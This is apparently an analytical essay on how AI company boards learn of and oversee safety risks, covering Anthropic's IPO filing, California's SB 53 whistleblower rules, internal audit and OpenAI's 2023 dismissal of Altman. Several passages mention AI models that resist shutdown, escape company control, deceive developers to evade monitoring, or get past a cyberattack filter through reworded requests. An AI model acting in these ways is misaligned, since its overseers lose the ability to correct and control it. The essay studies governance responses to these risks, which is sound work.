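An oversight claim belongs to the company because the directors harmed the company. A shareholder can bring the claim on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, but usually must first show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. To do so, the shareholder must show that at least half of the directors face a serious chance of liability or are not independent of someone who does.

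Anthropic has seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of them, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A shareholder would need to disqualify four of the seven. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and the board's chair, might be two of them, but the shareholder would still have to disqualify two others.

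Shareholders have to make this argument before they can demand documents in the lawsuit itself, so they rely on a separate right to inspect company records. Delaware narrowed that right in March 2025, and it now mainly covers formal documents, such as minutes, and materials given to the board "in connection with actions taken". It normally excludes emails. A court can order more, but only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and presents clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

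The change could greatly affect shareholders' access to an executive's warning. They could probably obtain a chief executive's memo if the board voted on it, but if the directors read it and took no action, the company could argue that the memo falls outside the definition. The law may therefore give shareholders the least access when the board's failure is most serious, although the minutes might still show that the warning existed.

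Anthropic, like OpenAI's operating company, is a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must weigh the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose, although OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions. A court will uphold a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake, and chose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

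Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing made such a suit much easier. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 2 percent of the company is worth about $40 billion, but shareholders now need only $2 million in shares, which is fewer than 18,000 at the opening price of $111.50. OpenAI is unlisted, so its shareholders still need 2 percent. The OpenAI Foundation holds far more than that and could sue the company's directors, but this is unlikely because the two boards overlap.

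The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California are the main people who can sue its directors for neglecting its mission. Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Altman partly as an early donor, but his claims concerned the charity's assets and OpenAI's promises to him. He did not accuse the directors of ignoring a safety warning.

No Delaware court appears to have ruled on whether an AI company's directors failed to oversee catastrophic risk. In the nearest recent case, current and former Meta directors and officers, including Zuckerberg, agreed in 2025 to a $190 million settlement over Facebook's handling of users' data. The shareholders could point to a federal regulator's order that Facebook had allegedly violated, an advantage that plaintiffs in a safety case might lack. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy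 groups are also suing Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm. The article describes a case against the companies and does not mention their directors.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish a prospectus describing the main risks to investors. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. In June, Axios had expected OpenAI's filing to be public by then too (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), but OpenAI later ruled out a 2026 listing.

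In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be capable of leading a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Anthropic warned investors in more general terms that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The passages quoted there give no probability or date, and several end by mentioning possible damage to Anthropic's business.

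In more specific passages of its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that models could "resist shutdown" or pass on hard-to-detect flaws to their successors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also told investors it makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

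The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. That description is fair, but the objection applies to the law rather than the filing, since a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares.

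Directors' liability for a company's registration statement is far more demanding than their duty of oversight. A majority of the board must sign the statement, and under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 investors can sue every director personally, including those who did not sign, if it contained a material misstatement or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading. Investors do not have to prove bad faith. To avoid liability, a director must show that he investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was accurate.

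A general warning to investors might not be enough if the danger has already appeared. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet for describing security failures as a possibility after it had allegedly discovered one. Anthropic's directors would therefore need to know whether managers had already seen the behaviour that the prospectus presents as a future risk.

Section 11 also has practical limits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that investors must trace their shares to the registered offering. People who bought on the stock exchange may find this difficult because Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading, as The Tech Portal reported. A prospectus that honestly describes a terrible risk satisfies the law, so Anthropic remains legally free to build technology that it has told investors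 might threaten humanity.

Public promises can create liability too. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its training and releases for as long as safety required and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Directors should know which is company policy, because investors can sue over a public statement that the speaker knew was misleading.

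### A one-in-ten warning

Suppose the chief executive of a listed public benefit corporation tells the board in a memo that the next model has a one-in-ten chance of escaping the company's control. People at AI companies already give warnings that are only slightly less specific. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, recently put the chance that AI destroys humanity within a decade at more than one in ten, according to The National's *As Anthropic gets set for a stock market listing* (2026). Unlike his estimate, which concerned AI in general, the memo concerns a product that the directors can delay.

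| Rule | What the directors would have to do | What the minutes should show |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment | Learn the important facts and make a decision | The evidence they read, the options they compared, any personal interests, the vote and the reasons |
| Oversight: reporting system | Receive regular safety reports, whether or not the chief executive chooses to send a memo | When the last report arrived and when the next is due |
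| Oversight: warning signs | Respond to the memo in good faith | Who must do what, by when, and later what came of it |
| Reliance on others | Have an honest reason to trust the people they rely on | Who advised them, and how they dealt with any disagreement |
| Public benefit | Weigh the danger to the public against investors' interests | How they weighed the two |
| California's AI law | Follow the published framework and avoid misleading statements about the risk | That they took legal advice on both points |
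| Securities law | Check that the company's statements to investors are still accurate | That someone made the check, and any correction |

None of these rules sets a maximum acceptable probability. The directors would have to find out what the chief executive means by "escape", since a model that briefly leaves a test environment is a different problem from one that nobody can shut down. They would also need to know what the estimate is based on and what would reduce it. If they looked into this honestly and then released the model without breaking any law, the business judgment rule would probably protect them.

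The best argument against the directors might come from public benefit law. A shareholder could argue that no person of sound judgment would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing control of a powerful AI. The directors would probably reply that a less careful rival was about to release something similar, and a judge might hesitate to call that irrational when many people in the industry believe it. Even if the shareholder won, the directors might not have to pay damages, because Delaware law by default does not treat a failure to balance these interests properly as bad faith or disloyalty if the directors had no personal stake.

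An oversight claim would be strongest if the directors never discussed the memo, or if they approved the release after learning that it violated the company's framework. The shareholder would still have to get the records, disqualify half the board and prove that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Thin minutes would not necessarily help the directors, because the court in the Blue Bell case was willing to infer that the board had never discussed a subject its minutes didn't mention.

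An oversight suit would also require a loss to the company, so if the model never escaped, there would probably be nothing to recover. If it escaped and caused great harm, any damages from the suit would go to the company, and most of the victims would have to sue the company itself under ordinary injury law.

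## How does safety information get from researchers to directors?

Suppose a researcher at an AI company tests a filter meant to stop a model from helping people carry out cyberattacks. In the spring, the filter blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests. When she rewords the requests, it blocks only 80, and the company plans to release a new version of the model in six weeks. The directors could delay the release if they knew about this result, but she has probably never met any of them.

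Her result could reach them in five ways:

| Route | Who can change or stop the message | When directors hear |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's report | Every manager between her and the board | Usually at the next board meeting |
| Safety framework reports | The staff who write them and the executives who approve them | Around decisions about a model, or at regular briefings |
| California's anonymous channel | The staff who run the channel | At least once a quarter |
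| Internal audit | The auditors, and managers if they control the auditors' budget or access | Anywhere from almost at once to a year later |
| Direct contact | Nobody | The same day, if anyone makes contact |

### The chief executive's report

A researcher's findings reach the board through her team leader, the head of safety and the chief executive, and detail can be lost at each step. The team leader might report that a filter blocks 80 percent of reworded requests. The head of safety, summarising a dozen tests, might write that the filter has some weaknesses and that a fix is under way. The chief executive, with ten minutes to cover safety, might tell the board that the safeguards remain strong and keep improving. The board would then not learn the 80 percent figure, even though nobody had lied.

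The message is also delayed. A careful manager will repeat a surprising test before telling anyone senior, which might take two weeks, and then try to repair the filter, which might take a month. Both delays are reasonable, but if directors meet quarterly, customers could be using the model before the next board meeting. At OpenAI, Kolter would not find the figure in the board papers either.

A chief executive who is afraid of the technology could instead make the result look more alarming than it is. If he wants the board to support a slowdown, he might show it the 80 and leave out a second filter that catches most of the remaining requests. An alarming report therefore needs the same checks as a reassuring one. Directors should see the original figure and find out whether the person who ran the test agrees with the summary.

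### Reports under the safety frameworks

At OpenAI, the evidence goes through the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to management, which decides under the SSC's oversight. The researcher's result could be left out at the start if the test plan did not call for reworded requests, or later, because management may decide without the SAG's advice. The SSC can demand a report on the filter, but it first has to suspect a problem.

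In 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models the company has deployed. Version 3.2, in force since 29 April, requires regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to the company's log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

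These powers are useful because an outside reviewer might still find the problem if a briefing left out the filter, and because managers could not give the job to a reviewer the trustees distrusted. But the company still proposes the reviewers, and the review starts from a document that the company wrote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, welcomes the new reports but also finds that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

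Even an honest report can lose important details when someone shortens it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The company's internal report on the model mentioned the gap and judged the risk of seriously underestimating the model's ability to be low. A director who saw only the test scores would not have known that they might be too reassuring.

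In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". A board paper that reported only the decision would have left out these caveats, which most needed the directors' attention.

### California's anonymous channel

California's AI safety act gives some employees a way around their managers. The act began as a bill known as SB 53, and people still use that name. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "covered employee" is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The act lists four kinds of incident:

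- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

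Every large frontier developer must offer covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it is large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. An employee can use the process if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and response.

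The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, this duty does not apply "with respect to that officer or director". The company then does not have to show the report to the accused person, but the exception does not expressly forbid it from doing so. If the accused is the chief executive, the other officers, most of whom work for him, still receive the report.

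A safety report made just after one quarterly update could wait three months before directors see it. That is most of the time between major model releases, which come out roughly every 110 days, according to a 2024 estimate cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025). California law requires a company to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials could therefore hear about an incident before the company's outside directors do.

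The researcher's failed test would not trigger those deadlines, because nothing has yet gone wrong outside the laboratory. She might also struggle to use the anonymous channel. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Her filter is meant to stop attacks that people direct, so its failure may not qualify. She would have a better case if the company's framework promised that the filter met a certain standard, because failing to follow the framework violates the act. The failure of a filter against biological weapons would be easier to report, since the act covers expert-level help with making them.

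LawAI also warns that a company may be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel. For example, only a handful of staff might know about the reworded requests. The act does not explicitly bar the company from looking for the author. It also does not say who should run the channel, so the person running it could be an executive who is the subject of the report.

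It is also unclear how many companies the act binds. In January 2026 LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. Others may have qualified without outsiders knowing how much computing power they had used, and more have probably qualified since.

### Could a chief scientist use it?

A chief scientist probably qualifies, because a chief scientist is normally an employee and the definition seems to fit anyone whose job includes keeping models under control. LawAI thinks the wording could cover a large share of a lab's staff or only a few safety specialists, and a court may have to decide. A chief technology officer in charge of security would also have a good claim, but a chief financial officer would have a much weaker one.

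The anonymous channel would be an odd choice for such a person, though. A chief scientist would probably be identifiable from the details in the report, and would be reporting to compliance staff of much lower rank. A chief executive could also fit a broad reading of the definition, but he would be reporting anonymously to his own subordinates.

Another part of the act would help executives more. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for giving safety information to "a person with authority over the covered employee". That means the board for a chief executive, and the chief executive for a chief scientist, presumably along with the board, since directors can usually dismiss any officer. A chief scientist could therefore write directly to the board with legal protection.

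Good faith is enough to use the channel, but to win a retaliation claim under this part of the act, an employee must have had "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation was real. If he shows that his warning contributed to his dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. That standard is demanding, but boards often remove executives for reasons as vague as a loss of confidence, which are hard to disprove.

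The act covers warnings about a colleague's honesty less clearly. An executive who accused the chief executive of lying would need to connect the lies to a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The act forbids developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and its text does not limit this to public statements. A company could still argue that what its chief executive tells its directors in private is not a statement by the company.

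Outside directors, contractors and outside evaluators are not protected because they are not employees. The fines for retaliation are also small. LawAI puts them at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of the act. A lawsuit in which the employee could win damages would deter a company more.

An executive who takes a safety concern only to the board may have less protection from retaliation under federal law than one who also reports it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the Supreme Court has ruled that the protection against retaliation in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, covers only people who report to the SEC.

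### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise their staff

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders who want to raise concerns, has pressed labs to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. By January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not.

The policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January covers employees, contractors and everyone else who works for the company. It separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". The researcher raises a safety concern if she reports that the filter fails, but she reports misconduct if she says that her manager deliberately hid the result in breach of company policy.

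A credible misconduct report goes to investigators, who gather documents and interview people. The company aims to acknowledge it within two business days and to give an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. If the allegation is serious, the company may notify the board's audit committee.

OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct, and states that its review of them is not a formal investigation. The compliance team discusses the concern with experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If the team isn't satisfied that they are, it may pass the concern to senior leaders, the SAG or the SSC "as appropriate". OpenAI tells staff that they will hear when the review ends, but the policy gives deadlines only in its section on misconduct.

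This approach makes sense for most technical disagreements. Researchers often argue about whether a test is fair, and a compliance officer who treated each argument as an accusation would soon stop people from speaking openly. But it leaves compliance staff, who work for the company, to judge whether a concern deserves the directors' attention, and the policy does not specify when they must take one to the SSC.

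AIWI finds the 2026 policy much better than the three-page version from 2024, and counts 8 of its 13 recommendations as at least partly met. It also finds that the policy does not promise the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that California requires, or a separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders. The law applies whether or not the policy repeats it, but an employee who has read only the policy would not know about these requirements.

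OpenAI may have weakened its protection for people who report concerns anonymously. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from trying to identify them. The main text of the new policy does not repeat that prohibition, though it promises to respect requests for anonymity and says the company cannot use the reporting system's metadata to identify people.

According to AIWI, Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while other violations fall under policies the company had not published. It is written for employees and board members, though outside research partners seem able to use it too. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer by default, but staff who distrust that officer can go to the board. In February 2026, Anthropic updated the policy to add more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether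 something might be a breach.

Under Anthropic's policy, the researcher would have to decide whether the failed filter broke a rule. Arguing that it did became harder when the company dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short. She would at least have a clear path to the board, but the director responsible for such reports has been Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. Staff with a concern about the chief executive would have good reason to want a different director.

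OpenAI's published policy lets more people raise more kinds of concern, while Anthropic's offers a more definite way to reach a director. Staff need both, but neither policy clearly provides both.

AIWI advises anyone with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting it internally. It cites research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 percent of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that internal reporting is not safe by default, although it does not show that reporting externally is safer, because most people who report a problem probably tell their employer first. Staff who fear retaliation are unlikely to give directors much information.

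### The case for internal audit

All the routes so far depend on someone deciding to send a message upwards, whereas internal auditors look for problems themselves. They check whether a company's controls work, and they report to the board, usually through its audit committee, not to management. Most large listed companies and banks have an internal audit team.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) bases his argument on the Three Lines Model, a common scheme for dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line, such as a risk or safety team, supports and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the work of the other two and so can assess them without assessing its own work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) resembles the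 second line because it advises the managers whose decisions it reviews.

According to Schuett, internal auditors could discover that a safety practice doesn't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud at ordinary companies. This evidence is encouraging, but the link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to hire good auditors. The results also may not carry over to AI safety, since checking a company's accounts is easier than checking whether a model is dangerous.

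Two years later, Gomez and colleagues worked out how a lab might set up such a team. They describe three levels of auditing. At the model level, auditors could check whether the researcher's test was sound and whether the filter really fails. At the level of the surrounding systems, they could check whether the company would notice someone exploiting the weakness. At the governance level, they could check whether the test result reached the people who decide on releases.

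Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts, can delay releases and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and stay accurate longer because reporting lines change more slowly than models do. They are also the most useful audits for a board that worries information isn't reaching it. An auditor could check which of the past year's failed safeguard tests were reported to the directors, and compare the researchers' original wording with what the board read. This requires no new science and would expose the kind of softening that removed the figure of 80.

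Gomez and colleagues consider three ways to staff the team. A lab could use its own employees, hire an outside firm, or appoint its own head of audit and bring in specialists as needed. Employees can see sensitive information with less risk of a leak, while an outside firm is more independent. They favour the third option, which lets the lab give different auditors different levels of access.

Audits could take place yearly, every few months, continuously or in response to events. The right interval depends on how quickly the findings go out of date. A yearly audit could be useful for checking how bad news travels through the company, but findings about the filter would be almost useless well before the next audit.

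An auditor's access matters most. An auditor who sees only policies and organisation charts will learn that the company has a procedure for reporting failed tests. To learn that someone ignored it, the auditor needs to interview staff, read the test results and sometimes inspect the model's logs and code. Gomez and colleagues suggest ways to limit the security risk of this access, such as showing sensitive material only in a closed room or granting access that expires.

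European rules give companies another reason to build an internal audit team. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Under commitment 8, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, a company that signs must assign responsibility for assessing whether its processes for managing systemic risk are adequate, and the results must be reported to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not require an internal audit team, so a company could give the job to another unit or an outside firm. An internal audit team could also carry out the internal checks promised in the White House accord.

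Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found few commitments to internal audit. Seven of the companies received 0 percent on that measure.

Schuett acknowledges the drawbacks. Audits slow people down, and their value depends on the auditors' ability to recognise a practice that doesn't work. Senior managers can also capture the audit team. A chief executive can do this without threats, by keeping the team small, delaying its access to data, or letting it be known that helpful auditors get better jobs elsewhere in the company. The board can reduce this danger by choosing the head of audit, setting the budget itself and meeting the auditors without managers present. Auditors who spend years among the company's staff may still come to share their assumptions, which is one reason to have embedded assessors from outside as well.

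### Talking to researchers directly

A director could also phone the researcher. This is the fastest route, and nobody can edit the researcher's account. Directors could make such direct contact routine by inviting the people who ran the main safety tests to committee meetings and speaking with them for part of each meeting without their managers.

Staff find it harder than directors do to start a conversation about safety. The AI Whistleblower Initiative found nothing in OpenAI's policy about taking a concern straight to the board's Safety and Security Committee after disagreeing with the compliance team's decision. An employee could email a director, but after the dismissals at OpenAI in 2026, they might reasonably fear losing their job.

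Direct contact has disadvantages even when everyone feels safe speaking up. Directors will hear most from confident people with strong opinions, who may not be right. A single result can also mislead. The researcher might not know about the second filter, and a director who demanded a delay on her word alone would look foolish. Managers will soon resent directors who bypass them every week. The best use of a direct conversation is probably to compare it with the official report and ask managers to explain any difference.

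### Why a strict board may hear less

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira (2007) showed how a tougher, more independent board could end up less informed. In their model, a chief executive knows more than his directors and chooses how much to tell them. What he tells them helps them advise him, but it also helps them monitor him and decide whether to overrule him. An independent board is more willing to overrule him, so he may tell it less. Shareholders can then be better off with a friendlier board.

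Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chief executive gains 12 points from good advice and loses 40 if the board overrules his release plan. A board that doesn't know about the failed filter neither advises nor overrules him.

If he tells a friendly board that the filter failed, it has a 20 percent chance of overruling him. His expected loss is 8 points, less than the 12 he gains from the board's advice, so he tells it. A strict board has a 50 percent chance of overruling him, which raises his expected loss to 20 points. Telling it would leave him 8 points worse off, so he keeps quiet. The strict board therefore never learns that the filter failed and never stops the release, whereas the friendly board stops it one time in five.

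The calculation changes if the strict board might also hear about the filter from an auditor or the researcher, a possibility outside the original model. If the chief executive has kept quiet, he gets no advice in time to use it, but he still faces a 50 percent chance that the board will overrule him once it finds out. His expected loss from silence is then 20 points multiplied by the chance of discovery. His loss from telling the board is 8 points, so he should tell it himself once the chance of discovery exceeds 40 percent. A good audit team could therefore make the chief executive's own reports more honest, which would let the board be strict and still hear from him.

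The model describes a chief executive who wants to protect his plans from the board. It may not fit one who brings the board a warning, since he might want the directors to share responsibility for a costly delay. It also assumes that he has the important information, but the figure of 80 might never have reached him. Its case for friendly boards is about shareholder value, while a failed safeguard could hurt people who own no shares.

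### What directors' share trading reveals

In *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (2010), Enrichetta Ravina and Paola Sapienza measured how much independent directors know by comparing the returns that directors and executives earned when they traded shares in their own companies. Directors who knew little should do no better than other investors and much worse than the executives.

Independent directors earned substantially higher returns than the market when they bought shares. They earned less than executives at the same company, but the difference was fairly small over most periods. Audit committee members did better than other independent directors. Independent directors also beat the market when they sold before bad news.

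These results suggest that outside directors can be well informed, at least about some things. They are also slight evidence against the idea that friendly boards hear more, because the gap between executives and directors was wider at companies with weak governance. This is not a direct test, since a company's governance can be weak for reasons unrelated to how friendly its board is.

But successful trading shows only that directors know things that affect the share price. They could predict next quarter's profits well without knowing that a filter misses a fifth of reworded harmful requests. Such a failure might not affect the price unless it led to a disaster or a scandal. The audit committee members' better trading results may come from the detailed financial reports they see, which follow accounting standards that took decades to develop. Safety committees do not yet have reports that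 follow comparable standards.

The method would also be hard to apply to the two labs whose safety arrangements are best documented. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, and Anthropic's began trading only in November 2026.

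## What happened when OpenAI's senior executives took concerns to its board in 2023?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman after two of his most senior colleagues had complained about his honesty and the way he ran the company. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Four days later, the board agreed to take Altman back.

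A single nonprofit board controlled OpenAI at the time. Three of its six members, Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, worked for the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

The best evidence about what the executives and directors told each other is sworn testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in spring 2026. The jury did not have to decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. The most detailed testimony on the memo is Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025. He still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, which may have softened his testimony about Altman. But he also admitted several things that embarrass only him, which are easier to believe.

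### Earlier reasons for doubt

According to Toner, the board's problems with Altman began long before the two executives complained. On a podcast in May 2024, she accused him of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright. She said the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She also said Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

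Both complaints are about omissions that may have innocent explanations. OpenAI has said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he stood to gain nothing from it. OpenAI's later directors said that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Managers may have thought the launch too minor to mention. A board responsible for safety would still want to hear about a new product before the public did.

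Toner's more serious complaint was that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, and that the directors therefore could not tell how well those processes worked. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* also reports that she accused him of lying about safety precautions.

One of those processes was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed models before release. In March 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal that Altman had told the directors, in the winter of 2022, that this committee had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the committee had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's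 approval. The directors learned of the test only because an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting.

If Hagey's report is right, these two incidents are the clearest link between Altman's candour and safety. They are also unusually easy to check, because a committee either recorded its approval or didn't. A director caught the error in the first incident by asking for a document, but the board learned of the second by luck.

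### What Sutskever and Murati gave the directors

Zeff's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (2024) reported Toner's account that executives brought serious allegations to the board in October 2023, and that two of them said they couldn't trust Altman. The two described "psychological abuse" and provided evidence, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*. Toner did not name them. In her trial testimony, she said one starting point was Sutskever confiding in her. She described a pattern of behaviour with "no one single cause", concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, Fortune (2026) reported.

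Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which became possible after several directors left. He then discussed his concerns with the three independent directors. One or all of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots.

Sutskever responded with his 52-page memo, which accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also sent the directors a similar memo about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had not obtained by the time of the deposition.

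When OpenAI's lawyer went through the Altman memo with him, Sutskever conceded that he knew much of it only second-hand:

| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | What he did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about the Deployment Safety Board | Murati's screenshots | He did not ask Kwon |
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, recounting a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive | He did not ask Lightcap |
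| Brockman's previous employer, Stripe, had "essentially fired" him | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |
| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati after she criticised him | Material from Murati | He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how he would run the company | Sutskever's own experience | He was one of the two people involved |

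Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, who had also raised concerns about Altman's management with the board. The directors may have thought two senior people were independently telling them the same thing, but on many points they had only Murati's word, directly and through Sutskever.

Her account may well have been accurate. At the 2026 trial she testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Screenshots are also better evidence than memory, but a screenshot shows one exchange, and the person who took it decides where it begins and ends.

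The first claim in the table deserved the most attention because it concerned a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board or whether Altman had wanted it to, though at the time he had thought he knew. A director could probably have established the main facts in an afternoon by asking Kwon what he had told Altman and checking the committee's records.

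The memo suggested people the directors could talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, both of OpenAI. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up on this, and did not remember discussing it with the other directors. They may have made enquiries without telling him. He called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation", but by his account there was little investigation. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

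### Why they did not tell Altman

Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he worried it might leak. Sutskever said that if Altman found out about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Toner said on the podcast that the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

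They had some grounds for this fear. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner co-wrote and published in October 2023, praised Anthropic for delaying Claude's release and criticised the excitement ChatGPT had set off. Altman objected. The Decoder reported allegations that he then met directors one by one to try to get her removed, playing their statements off against each other. Sutskever also thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" and testified that he had supported Toner's removal at least at one point.

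The board's makeup made secrecy more important. The three independent directors were only half of the board, so they could not have met formally without a fourth member. If Altman and Brockman opposed a dismissal, it needed the votes of all three independent directors and Sutskever. Altman could have kept his job by winning over any one of those four.

Sutskever was therefore both the main accuser and the deciding vote. A larger board could have heard his evidence and then voted without him, but this one needed his vote to dismiss Altman.

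Because the board acted in secret, Altman also had no chance to answer the allegations before the vote. He might have cleared up some of them in minutes, or given false answers that the directors could compare with the documents. The board could instead have placed him on leave, had lawyers secure the company's records, and then questioned him along with the people named in the memo. Staff might have revolted over a suspension too, but the directors would have had a proper case to show them.

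### From dismissal to reinstatement

On 17 November, Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, and Sutskever told him that the board was dismissing him. This account comes from Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, as retold in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Hao drew on more than 300 interviews, many with current and former OpenAI staff.

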